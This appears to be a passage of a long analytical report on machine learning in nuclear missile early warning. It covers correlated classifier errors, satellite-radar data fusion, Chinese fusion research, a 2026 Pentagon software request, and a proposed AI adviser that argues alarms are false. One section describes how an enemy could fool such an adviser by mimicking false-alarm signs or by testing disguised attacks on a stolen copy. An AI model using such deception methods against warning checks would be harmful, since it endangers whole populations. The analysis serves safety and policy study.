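| True error rate of each model | Measured error correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.50 |

The models' real errors are independent in both rows. But as real errors become rarer, wrong labels account for a larger fraction of the errors counted in the test, and each wrong label counts as an error for both models. Archived missile tracks may have wrong labels too, so anyone comparing two filters should first have experts review the tracks that both filters got wrong.

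Wrong labels do not fully explain why networks fail together. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, so there was no doubt about which object each image showed. Li used 40 classifiers, each from a different family of designs. Half of them were used to find the combination of objects and backgrounds that produced the lowest accuracy, and the other half were then tested on new photographs. The second group's accuracy was 43.7 per cent on that combination, compared with 50.3 per cent on random ones. This comparison used only the 14 classifiers that the pasting itself did not disturb. Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop. Classifiers with different designs had apparently learned to rely on the same surroundings.

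A filter trained on missile tests could likewise come to rely on launch location, because the tests take place at only a few sites. A second filter from another company could do the same, and both might then dismiss a launch from an unfamiliar place as a false alarm.

There is at least one reported exception. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of ImageNet's labels, describes the errors of two very different large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, as uncorrelated. It takes this finding from earlier work and uses it to estimate how many labels are wrong. If the result holds up, two models can both be highly accurate without making correlated errors, though models whose errors are uncorrelated on photographs may still make correlated errors on infrared tracks.

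People differ from models more than many models differ from each other. *LAION-C* (2025) used images unlike those in ordinary training data and measured how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of error, the results ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A human reviewer could therefore catch errors that a second network would share with the first, but not by deferring to the machine, as many of the radiologists did.

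### Shared data and shared starting points

Design mattered a great deal in the driving simulator, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that it barely mattered, probably because adding one layer changes a network very little. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, compared very different learning methods on the same small photographs in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler networks and of models built from decision trees. They trained the models on just 2,000 images and did not try to make them accurate, so some of the difference may reflect how badly each method did.

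Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and adapt it to their task, so products from different companies have a common origin. Li and colleagues found substantial correlations between models adapted from the same pretrained model, but in this test they compared average scores on different tasks. Those scores show whether a good starting model tends to produce good products, but not whether the products fail on the same inputs.

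Research on language models addresses that question more directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on two judges, models that grade other models' answers, trained from the same base model with only the random seed changed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining a model with another seed is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but here it added little.

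Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why it might not. Models trained on the same data can fail together for two reasons. If a model fails because of an unlucky random choice in training, another run may well succeed. If it fails because the data contain no relevant example, every run will lack the same information. The authors' example is a rare group that makes up a share s of all cases. The chance that none of its members appears among n training examples is

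(1 − s)^n

Suppose a type of missile accounts for one launch in 1,000 and an archive holds 3,000 launches. There is a 5 per cent chance that the archive contains no example of that type. In that case, all filters trained on the archive would be equally unprepared for it, however many there were.

Splitting the archive among three filters would not solve the problem. Each would get 1,000 launches, with a 37 per cent chance that none is of the missile. The chance that all three filters lack an example is still 5 per cent. A majority vote would be much worse, because at least two filters would lack an example 31 per cent of the time. Splitting is less harmful if the system dismisses a track only when all three agree, but each filter also loses two thirds of its data on every other kind of launch. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of shared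 failure. For missile warning, that would mean recordings from another country's sensors, or from satellites that observed launches missing from the first archive.

### Infrared images and radar

Work on infrared detection also suggests that training data matter more than the choice of model. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven YOLO models of two generations and several sizes to find drones in thermal images. The mix of training data affected the results more than a model's generation or size did. Even the best combination missed over 40 per cent of the drones.

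The misses were more common when the drone was very small, when it flew in front of a cluttered city background, and during thermal crossover, when the drone and its background give off about the same amount of heat. The camera records almost no contrast during thermal crossover, so a second network would have no more information to use, however different its design or training.

Lenhard and colleagues also found that public collections of heat images contain traces of the equipment that made them, such as time stamps, sharpening and lens reflections. A network can learn to rely on these traces instead of the drone. If two companies train on the same collection, their networks may learn the same shortcut, and both could fail when the camera changes.

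Radar does not depend on heat, but engineers who design self-driving cars have found that even sensors that work in different ways can fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar may both fail to recognise because the software for each has trouble separating it from the background. It concludes that using different physical principles reduces common causes of failure without eliminating them.

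Faults outside the sensors can also make several of them unreliable at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera, because the radar still measures distance. It can break down when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when a calibration error shifts the position of everything a sensor reports. Each sensor may still appear to be working normally, so the system needs separate timing and calibration checks to detect these faults.

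## One learned model for satellite and radar data: Chinese research and a US request of 2026

The physical differences between a satellite and a radar protect against shared errors only if the software keeps their data separate. Researchers in China have published methods for merging data from several sensors, and in September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that does something similar. Merging can make each detection more reliable but also weaken dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack.

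### Three designs and one bad sensor

Suppose sunlight reflecting off clouds makes a warning satellite report missiles that don't exist. A radar covering the region the missiles should have reached by now detects nothing.

In the oldest design, people compare separate assessments. The satellite's software builds a track, and its crew reports how confident they are. The radar's software and crew do the same. If one crew reports an attack and the other reports nothing, an officer at the command centre knows which report came from which sensor, can telephone either site, and can hold the warning in the meantime. This takes time, and an officer in a hurry may still misjudge the reports.

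A second design gives each sensor its own learned model and combines their outputs with a formula. Suppose the satellite sensor is faulty and its model puts the probability of a missile at 0.999. The radar model puts it at 0.02, which includes the chance that the radar missed something small. If the formula starts from even odds and treats the two outputs as independent, it multiplies odds of 999 to 1 by odds of 1 to 49. The result is about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, in favour of a missile, because the faulty sensor's model was the more certain one. Averaging the probabilities would give 51 per cent, and taking the lower one would give 2 per cent. The system still produces both original probabilities, so an operator can see that the radar disagreed if the designers chose to store and display them.

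In the third design, one model takes in the satellite and radar data together and returns a single score. Its inner layers mix the two, so there may be no separate radar result for an operator to check. Its response to bad satellite data depends on its training. If the training data included many cases of glare on the satellite and nothing on the radar, the model may have learned to reject them. Otherwise, it may follow whichever sensor was usually more accurate in training. Engineers can blank out the radar data and run the model again, but this shows only how much the model relied on the radar. A separate analysis of the same radar data might have produced a different result.

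| Design | Effect of the bad satellite data | Can the operator tell which sensor saw what? |
|---|---|---|
| People compare separate assessments | One report of an attack, one of nothing | Yes |
| A formula combines separate verdicts | Depends on the formula | Only if the display keeps both verdicts |
| One model takes all the data | Depends on the training examples | Only in part, by rerunning the model without one sensor |

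A radar search that finds nothing is evidence against an attack only if the radar was working. With separate verdicts, the formula can leave out a broken radar. A single model needs an explicit signal that the data are missing, because otherwise it may process a row of zeros as if the radar had found an empty sky.

### What fusion gains and what it gives up

The best argument for fusing raw data is that two weak signals can add up to a clear one. Comparing two alarm rules shows how much this helps, with each sensor's output measured in standard deviations of its random noise. The first rule raises an alarm only if both outputs exceed 3. The second raises an alarm if their sum exceeds 6.55, a limit that produces the same number of false alarms from noise.

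| Situation | Both sensors must exceed 3 | Total must exceed 6.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone: chance of a false alarm | 1.8 in a million | 1.8 in a million |
| A missile adds 5 to each sensor: chance of a miss | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Glare adds 10 to the satellite only: chance of a false alarm | 0.13% | 99.3% |

Adding the signals cuts the misses to about a sixth, because a strong reading from one sensor can make up for a weak reading from the other. The glare gets through for the same reason, since its total is ten and the rule treats ten from one sensor the same as five from each.

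A learned model can do better than plain addition because it can learn that real missiles usually appear in both sensors. But it needs examples of errors that affect only one sensor, and the most important error may be one that nobody foresaw, like the sunlit cloud of 1983. Requiring each sensor to pass its own test protects against such an error without needing examples.

Fusion also works better when a sensor is lost. If an attack destroys the radars, a strict rule requiring two sensors makes confirmation impossible, while a fused system can still use the remaining data. This helps with tracking missiles and warning people to take cover. But however high the score is, officers deciding whether to retaliate need to know that it now comes from satellites alone.

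Faint targets strengthen the case for fusion. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers emit much less infrared than ballistic missiles, so they are hard to confirm with two kinds of sensor. They think the Chinese military wants to detect such targets mainly for air and missile defence. Fusion suits that task well because wrongly trusting a fused score may waste an interceptor, whereas waiting for perfect agreement between sensors may let a warhead through.

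### How a Chinese algorithm overrules a sensor

Much of the Chinese research also concerns missile defence. *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition* (Li, Zhou and Lin, 2015) addresses the case in which jamming or disguise makes one sensor disagree with the rest. Two of the three researchers worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. Their system uses the second design, in which each sensor produces a separate result and a formula combines them.

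They started from Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining evidence. When each sensor divides its belief among the same separate classes, the rule multiplies the beliefs in each class and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With five sensors whose beliefs that an object is a warhead are a₁ to a₅, the combined belief is

a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄ × a₅ / K

where K is the sum of the equivalent products for every class. In one of their simulated cases, four sensors leaned slightly towards a warhead and the fifth ruled it out.

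| | Warhead | Decoy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance radar | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Friend-or-foe query | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Airborne radar | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Receiver for radio signals | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Optical sensor | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Result of Dempster's rule | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Result of the new method | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Dempster's rule does badly here because a zero from one sensor is enough to rule out the warhead. The result is "other", a class that no sensor had rated above 0.35. The new method first leaves out the conflicting sensor and combines the other four, which gives 0.87 for a warhead. An expert system then uses intelligence and knowledge of the targets and sensors to replace the conflicting reading. In this case it changed that sensor's belief in a warhead from 0 to 0.75, and combining that with the 0.87 gives 0.97.

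The sensor that had ruled out a warhead was therefore counted as evidence for one. Li and colleagues do not derive the 0.75, and they leave the problem of how to set this expert trust to future work. In *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust*, published a year later, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016) proposed two ways to set the weights. The 2015 design also allows the result from the four agreeing sensors to feed into the expert system. The replacement verdict may then partly repeat that result, and the final step would count it twice.

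The simulations do not test whether the method can recognise a dissenting sensor that is right, because the authors treated "warhead" as the correct answer in all four cases, so overruling the dissent always improved the result. The multiplication also assumes that the sensors provide independent evidence, and four verdicts of about one half justify a combined belief of 0.87 only if they do. If all four came from the same faulty database, the combined belief should have stayed near one half.

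Other Chinese methods also give more weight to results that agree. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* describes a model that gives a sensor more weight if its method is reliable and its result matches the others. In simulations, the model suppressed isolated odd results, which is sensible if an enemy has fooled one sensor. In attack warning, though, the odd result could come from the only radar, while the other sensors are satellites all looking at the same cloud.

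Repeated looks can create false confidence too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, used a neural network to combine several features from several sensors, then merged each moment's result with the next until the score passed a threshold. They reported that the method resisted noise well. Random noise tends to cancel out over time, but glare can last for minutes. If a system kept receiving a score of 0.6 while nothing changed, and treated each one as new evidence, ten looks would raise the combined score to 98 per cent.

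These papers report tests on simulations, and none shows that China has put such a method into service. They mostly concern sorting warheads from decoys after a launch, whereas a warning centre must first decide whether a launch has happened.

### The Jamestown analysis

In their April 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, Richter and Tom nevertheless read such research as a sign of how China may handle attack warnings. They judge that China's system for launching before an enemy's warheads explode probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard. China has built the large warning radars and infrared satellites needed for one, so their doubt is about the rules and software that connect the two.

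Richter and Tom draw some of their evidence from what Chinese military writers value. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but contains very little on false alarms. One director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mostly about misses, unlike US military analysts. The rest comes from the work on fusion, including a study by people linked to a missile test complex at Korla, and from Chinese analysts' optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom fear that operators under time pressure would trust a confident assessment based on fused data instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

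Richter and Tom also report evidence of caution from a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, which used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. They think China is unlikely to maintain such a system.

Richter and Tom name three signs that would suggest China does require two separate confirmations. Operators might treat fused results only as advice and still check other sensors. Each type of sensor might have its own algorithms or assessments. Or leaders might talk more about the risk of false alarms. Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions, but they acknowledge that secrecy makes a confident judgement difficult and that fusing data does not rule out a two-sensor requirement.

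One of the papers they cite comes closer to the first two signs than their account suggests. In *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2020) propose a classifier for infrared satellite detections alone. Developers would build a library of false targets from maps of hot spots and reflective ground, weather-satellite data and forecasts of spacecraft positions. When a detection crossed the alarm threshold, the classifier would compare its features with those of the false targets in the library. If it classified the detection as false, it would notify the operators to help them decide, and it would record the event so that developers could improve later versions.

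That assessment comes from one type of sensor and leaves the decision to people. It would fit easily into a system that also required radar confirmation. But none of the five groups of remedies the review discusses, which range from noise reduction to fault diagnosis, involves checking against radar data. The review therefore supports Richter and Tom's observation that Chinese researchers look for technical fixes at the sensor, but it gives little evidence about whether the command centre compares sensors afterwards.

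Their evidence supports their closing judgement, that robust dual phenomenology does not seem to be a strategic priority for China, better than it supports the stronger claim that the safeguard is probably missing. A government that keeps its warning procedures secret might not publish a two-sensor rule even if it had one. Engineers also work on fusion in countries that have such a rule, as the Pentagon's request shows.

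### The Pentagon's request

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports to give a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires new data to be ready to view within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two. Companies were given until 24 September 2026 to respond.

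DIU does not say that the tool would serve nuclear attack warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes it as an aid for missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. DIU does not appear to have announced a contract by early October, but the deadline was recent and the companies it selects still have to pitch their proposals in a second phase.

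The request includes some useful safeguards. The software must provide confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance (a record of where the data came from). Companies must also document their models, training data and test data so the government can evaluate them.

Provenance solves only part of the traceability problem. A record might show that a score of 95 per cent drew on one satellite and one radar, but not that the radar had found nothing. The system needs a separate verdict from each sensor to show that, and DIU does not explicitly ask for one.

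DIU wants the alerts to work whether an analyst acts on each one, a person supervises the system and can step in, or the process is automated. It also wants direct links to other machines to drive automated command and control. A provenance record protects an analyst who has time to read it, but if another program acts on the score two seconds after the data arrive, the record mainly helps investigators afterwards. The request gives figures for speed and data volume, but none for acceptable false alarms or misses.

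In launch warning, the speed of data fusion is also limited by the sensors, because satellites detect missiles minutes before radars do. Software that can merge the two sets of data in two seconds cannot do so until the radar data arrive. Until then, the fused score is based only on satellite data, and an officer would be wrong to read it as agreement between two sensors.

A fused missile-defence tool can exist alongside separate channels for confirming a nuclear attack, so the request's emphasis on fusion and speed does not show that the United States has lost interest in dual phenomenology. For the same reason, Chinese fusion papers are weaker evidence that China lacks interest in it. The comparison is limited because the US two-sensor requirement is public and China has published nothing equivalent.

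Running both fused and separate analyses is also the sensible design. Missile-defence crews could use the fused track, while officers who must confirm an attack would also see separate satellite and radar scores. The system would hold the warning for checking if the fused score was high but either separate score was not. The extra computing would cost little compared with the sensors. DIU says a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition, so it would be best to settle this choice before the prototype is finished.

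### How different sensors come to share errors

Separate verdicts do not protect against a mistake that affects both. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to check for this in groups of AI agents that vote on whether to change a computer system. The method counts the fewest separate faults that could affect enough voters to approve a bad change. If three of five votes are enough and three voters read the same corrupted or out-of-date data, that number is one, even if the three voters are different models.

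In launch warning, a rule that both a satellite and a radar must confirm an attack scores two if the sensors have nothing in common, and one if both rely on the same faulty database. He and Yu prove that adding voters cannot raise the score if the number of votes required stays the same, and that discovering another shared source can lower the score but never raise it. An engineer can therefore claim independence only with respect to the listed faults. The score does not reflect how likely each fault is, but even a rare shared fault can cause most of the joint failures, as in the beta-factor calculation.

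Such a fault can come from training labels. If an archive gives the satellite and radar recordings of an event the same label, two models that never exchange data will both learn from a crew's wrong dismissal. The classifier that Li and colleagues proposed in 2020 would add the events it judged false to its own records. Unless somebody checked those events against outside evidence, the classifier could later train on its own mistakes, and a radar model that took its labels from the same records would learn them too.

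A shared simulator could also give radar and infrared networks the same error. Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*, trained a network to distinguish warheads, two kinds of decoy and debris by their radar echoes, which they produced by simulating flight paths and reflected radio waves. Liu, Lü and colleagues (2010), in *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Infrared Ballistic Space Target*, simulated how similar objects heat up, move and radiate in space, and trained a network on the infrared results. Nothing indicates that the two teams shared a simulator, but a single programme could easily generate both kinds of data from one simulated flight. If the simulated warhead tumbled too slowly, its radar echo and infrared signal would both vary too slowly, and networks trained on them would learn the same wrong pattern.

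A shared threat model, a set of assumptions about how enemy missiles look and fly, can have the same effect without any learning. *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognition method that uses residuals, the differences between an object's measured track and the track predicted by a model of its flight. The flight model includes the Earth's size and shape and the effect of air drag. If satellite and radar software both test tracks against the same model of this kind, a missile that manoeuvres unexpectedly may fail both tests. DIU wants its tool to update its models of weapons' performance in real time. This would help with a new missile, but a false track included in an update could affect how the system evaluates data from every sensor.

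Even if a satellite and a radar use separate models, the way their data are prepared can let an error in one affect the other. A satellite warning may direct the radar to search an area with a lower detection threshold than it uses elsewhere. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 standard deviations of the noise would raise the chance that noise alone exceeds it at a given point from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent, so a false satellite warning would make a false confirmation there about 17 times as likely. Software that matches detections could also pair a false infrared track with an unrelated satellite or piece of debris that the radar detected nearby.

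Sometimes both sensors correctly detect the same harmless object. The 2020 review by Li and colleagues lists sunlit spacecraft among the causes of false infrared alarms, partly because they can appear to move like missiles. Spacecraft also give a clear radar echo. The review also describes a US satellite warning of a missile in December 1990 that turned out to be a B-52 bomber, a few hours before Iraq launched a real Scud missile. A radar in range would have detected the bomber too. In such cases, agreement between the sensors doesn't establish that there is an attack, so the crew has to rely on the object's path, a flight plan or a catalogue of known spacecraft.

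Engineers can test for some of these connections by corrupting the satellite data in a copy of the system and checking whether the radar result changes. If it does, the two are linked somewhere in the live processing. The test cannot detect a wrong label or a bad simulation used to train both models. To find those, engineers need a record of where each model's examples, labels and assumptions came from, as well as the data behind each alert.

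## The proposal for an algorithm that argues an alarm is false

Filters and fused trackers process sensor data before officers have decided that a warning is serious. In 2019 Sankaran, then at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed using AI after that decision. His algorithm would look for evidence that an attack warning was false and, if it found any, advise leaders to hold back. He made the proposal in a short essay that contains no detailed design and reports no test.

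### What Sankaran proposed

Sankaran describes two kinds of stress on people in the nuclear chain of command. The first comes from having too much information and too little time. He thinks the warning system already relieves much of this stress, and that better AI might relieve only a little more. The second comes from the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves a decision-maker little to do except endorse the sensor data. Sankaran wants software that could give the decision-maker reasons to doubt a warning. It would examine the warning from several angles, not all of them technical, and developers would train it on past false alerts and warning-system failures.

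A filter such as Northrop's is meant to spare crews thousands of false tracks a month, whereas this adviser would deal with the few warnings that crews had already passed upwards. It would leave each warning in place and add a case against it. If the adviser wrongly disputed a real attack, officers would still have the warning and could wait for radar data. An error by the adviser is therefore easier to correct than one by a filter, but it would reach people deciding about nuclear war.

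Russia already gives a similar role to a person. According to Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia's system automatically alerts the country's leaders when it detects a launch. The duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error and should go no further.

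Sankaran's two main examples call for different kinds of advice. In September 1983, Petrov decided that a warning was false. Later that year, NATO held an exercise that simulated a nuclear war, and some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. The Soviet alert was real, so an algorithm trained to recognise false alerts would have had no false alert to detect. Advising restraint in that case meant judging what the Soviet leaders intended. A presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", which suggests that more information might have led him to a worse decision.

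### How much a "false alarm" verdict should count

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, report that Petrov put the odds of a real strike at 50/50. Suppose an officer starts from the same odds and then receives a "false alarm" verdict from the adviser. With A for a real attack and F for the verdict, Bayes' rule gives

odds of an attack after the verdict = odds before × P(F | A) / P(F | not A)

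The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose the adviser uses evidence independent of the satellites and returns a "false alarm" verdict in 90 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of real attacks. That verdict then lowers the odds of an attack from 1:1 to 1:18, a probability of about 5 per cent.

Now suppose the adviser also reads the satellite data. In some share s of false alarms, whatever misled the warning system misleads the adviser too. To the adviser these cases look like real attacks, so it calls only 5 per cent of them false. Then

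P(F | not A) = 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.05 × s

| Share of false alarms that mislead both | Probability of an attack after a "false alarm" verdict | Probability of an attack if the adviser finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| Half | 10% | 64% |
| Nine in ten | 27% | 52% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If the adviser reads exactly the same faulty data in the same way, its verdict should not change the officer's mind at all.

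The right-hand column shows a drawback that Sankaran does not discuss. If a good adviser looks for signs of a false alarm and finds none, the alarm is more likely to be real. Software meant to encourage restraint would then strengthen the case for retaliation. The danger is greatest when officers overestimate the adviser's independence. In the third row, the adviser finds nothing wrong in about 86 per cent of false alarms. When it finds nothing wrong, an officer who thought it was fully independent would put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent instead of the correct 52.

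An adviser that always argued for restraint would avoid this problem, but its verdict would be worthless as evidence because it would be the same in every case. Its arguments could still help by pointing to something the officer had overlooked.

The effect of the adviser's verdict also depends on how likely the officer thought an attack was beforehand. In a crisis, an officer might already think an attack 90 per cent likely. A "false alarm" verdict from the fully independent adviser would lower that to 33 per cent, which is still high enough to justify sending bomber crews to their aircraft but would make a launch much harder to justify.

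To be independent, the adviser needs evidence from outside the warning system. Some of this evidence could be ready before an alarm, such as a schedule of tests and exercises, or a forecast of when sunlit cloud will be in a satellite's line of sight. Political evidence is harder to use. Horowitz and colleagues say there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack, and that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears being struck.

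Political evidence may also come from people who share their leaders' assumptions. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program intended to tell leaders when the United States was gaining so large an advantage that they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. An algorithm designed to find reasons for calm could have the opposite problem if officials supplied only reassuring reports.

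### Too few false alarms to learn from

Warning centres have recorded many missile launches, but Hruby and Miller note that there are few data on failures of warning systems, so developers would have to simulate more failures. With so few real cases, a model can easily learn a coincidental pattern. If developers recorded 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts about each of the four best-known Cold War false alarms, and yes and no were equally likely for each fact, about 12 of the facts would be the same in all four cases by chance.

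The training set would also contain no real nuclear missile attacks. If every serious warning in the archive was false, a model could score perfectly by labeling them all false.

In reply, a developer could say that the adviser needs examples of faults, and that most faults never cause a serious alarm. Engineers could produce thousands of examples on a copy of the system by corrupting messages, freezing sensors or feeding in test data. Recordings of ordinary missile launches could stand in for part of a real attack. This approach would work well for known kinds of computer fault, but less well for an unusual natural event or a political crisis.

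Some useful checks need no training data. An engineer could write rules to detect the signs that showed the June 1980 alarm was false, such as command posts being shown different attacks. The shortage of data is therefore a good reason not to rely on a trained model to judge whether a warning is false, but it doesn't rule out software that assembles evidence against the warning.

### A new cause next time

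The four alarms had different causes (the Moon, a simulation, a computer chip and sunlit cloud), so examples of the first three would not have helped a model recognise the fourth. Statisticians sometimes estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. For these alarms, the estimate is four out of four. If the three false displays of May and June 1980 are counted separately and all had the same cause, it is three out of six. Both samples are tiny, but neither suggests that the next cause will be familiar.

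But an adviser doesn't always have to identify the cause. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the alarms before anyone had explained them. An adviser could likewise work out what each sensor should have detected by now if the attack were real, and compare this with what it did detect. That requires knowing how the sensors behave when they work, which engineers understand well. As Petrov found, though, such a comparison is little use in the first minutes of a satellite alarm.

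Filling that gap by treating anything unfamiliar as a probable false alarm would be a mistake. A large nuclear attack would be unlike anything in the archive, so the algorithm might argue that a real warning was false. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Saltini gives the example of a model that mistakes incoming missiles for a meteor.

### An attack that looks like a false alarm

If an adviser looks for signs of a false alarm, an enemy could try to reproduce them. The enemy could launch only a few missiles at first, wait for a day when the satellites face sunlit cloud, or insert obvious errors into the defender's computers shortly before a real launch. Hruby and Miller warn that an enemy could also tamper with images or signals to hide a launch.

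Suppose an enemy learned how to produce a "false alarm" verdict in half of real attacks instead of 5 per cent. In the example with the independent adviser, the verdict would then lower the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to 36 instead of 5. If the enemy could produce the verdict in 90 per cent of attacks, it would not lower the probability at all.

People can be deceived in the same way, and an enemy who had read about Petrov might also start with a small attack. But an enemy who stole a copy of the adviser could test thousands of disguised attacks on it in advance, which nobody can do with a duty officer. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that adversaries could extract sensitive data from military AI models and cause them to misjudge threats.

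The best defence of the proposal is that an enemy must limit a real attack to disguise it convincingly as a false alarm. Attacking with only five missiles leaves most of the defender's weapons intact, and relying on sunlight for the disguise means waiting for the right day. The attack must also still look like a false alarm once radar data arrives. If the defender's submarines can retaliate later, the disguise gains the enemy only minutes of doubt.

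This reply is much weaker for a country whose weapons or command posts might not survive those minutes. A few missiles from a submarine could be enough to kill the leaders. An adviser of this kind suits a country that could wait even without it. Chinese officials, whom Horowitz and colleagues also describe as more worried about missed attacks than false alarms, would probably see it as a risk.

### Trusting the adviser too much, or ignoring it

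Automation bias could lead officials to accept a bad verdict, but they might also reject a good one. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human after a mistake.

Either distrust or excessive trust is plausible, because a president might first encounter the adviser during an attack warning. Hruby and Miller describe research suggesting that distrust comes first and excessive trust develops with use. Warning crews would use the adviser in drills, so they might come to trust it too much while the president still distrusted it.

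One argument for the proposal is that trusting a wrong "false alarm" verdict usually does less harm than trusting a wrong report of an attack, at least for a country that can retaliate later. SIPRI is concerned that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting, but Sankaran's algorithm would mostly bias them against it. However, if the algorithm found nothing wrong with a false alarm, it could make the decision-maker more likely to act.

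Careful wording would reduce both risks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) compare two labels for the same activity at a missile site, "fueling" and "preparing to launch". The first describes what the software detected, while the second is a conclusion that may be wrong. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov's screen should have reported a flash instead of a missile strike, though they accept that the officer would then need an extra step to interpret the flash.

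An adviser could follow the same principle by stating that a named radar should have detected the missiles two minutes ago and has detected nothing. An officer can check that statement with a telephone call. The display should also list incomplete checks, so that nobody mistakes a lack of objections for confirmation. These measures make the advice useful even to someone who doesn't trust the software, though they don't ensure that a frightened leader will listen.

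### Fault detectors and signature checks

Narrower tools would avoid some of these problems. Hruby and Miller suggest that machine learning could diagnose sensor failures, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches from the same location. Agahi supports both ideas and cites past technical failures as a reason for the first.

A fault detector is the easier of the two to build. Sensors and computers run all day and break down in ordinary ways, so developers have plenty of examples and can test the detector by causing faults on purpose. But "technical failure" covers several kinds of problem, and the Cold War alarms show that such a tool would catch few of them.

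| False alarm | Sensor-fault detector | Comparison with known launches | Evidence from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | No help: the radar was working | Might have helped, if it used radar tracks | Khrushchev was in New York |
| NORAD, 1979 | No help: the sensors were working | No sensor signature to compare | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| NORAD, 1980 | Only if it also monitored outgoing messages | No sensor signature to compare | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
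| Oko, 1983 | No help: the satellite was working | Doubtful: the glare had already passed as a launch | Radar, but only later |

Even without machine learning, a tool that checked for the original infrared detection behind each reported missile would have exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

Comparing launches by location has another weakness, because the United States test-fires its land-based missiles from the coast of California, not from the fields where it keeps them ready for war. A foreign warning centre therefore has few or no recorded launches from those fields to compare with a suspected attack. If the software treated a poor match as a sign of error, it would be most likely to label as errors the launches from those fields, which matter most. It is safer to use a good match to support a warning than to use a poor match to dismiss one.

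### Would AI make warning safer?

Some of the disagreement is about time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis, though she also fears false positives. SIPRI argues that military AI may push leaders to react faster and so make mistakes more likely. Both could be right, because a government might use the minutes saved by faster software to check the warning, or might simply expect an earlier decision. Sankaran's adviser would give leaders a reason to use the time they have, though it wouldn't save any.

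Others disagree about whether the machines would be accurate enough. Horowitz and colleagues think more advanced automation could reduce false alarms, but they call many of the possible gains in nuclear command speculative. By "automation" they mostly mean systems with hand-written rules, and in 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to handle such tasks without human control. Depp and Scharre are more hopeful that AI could improve warning if militaries implement it properly. They ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms. Such systems could still make many of the same errors, as in the image-recognition experiments.

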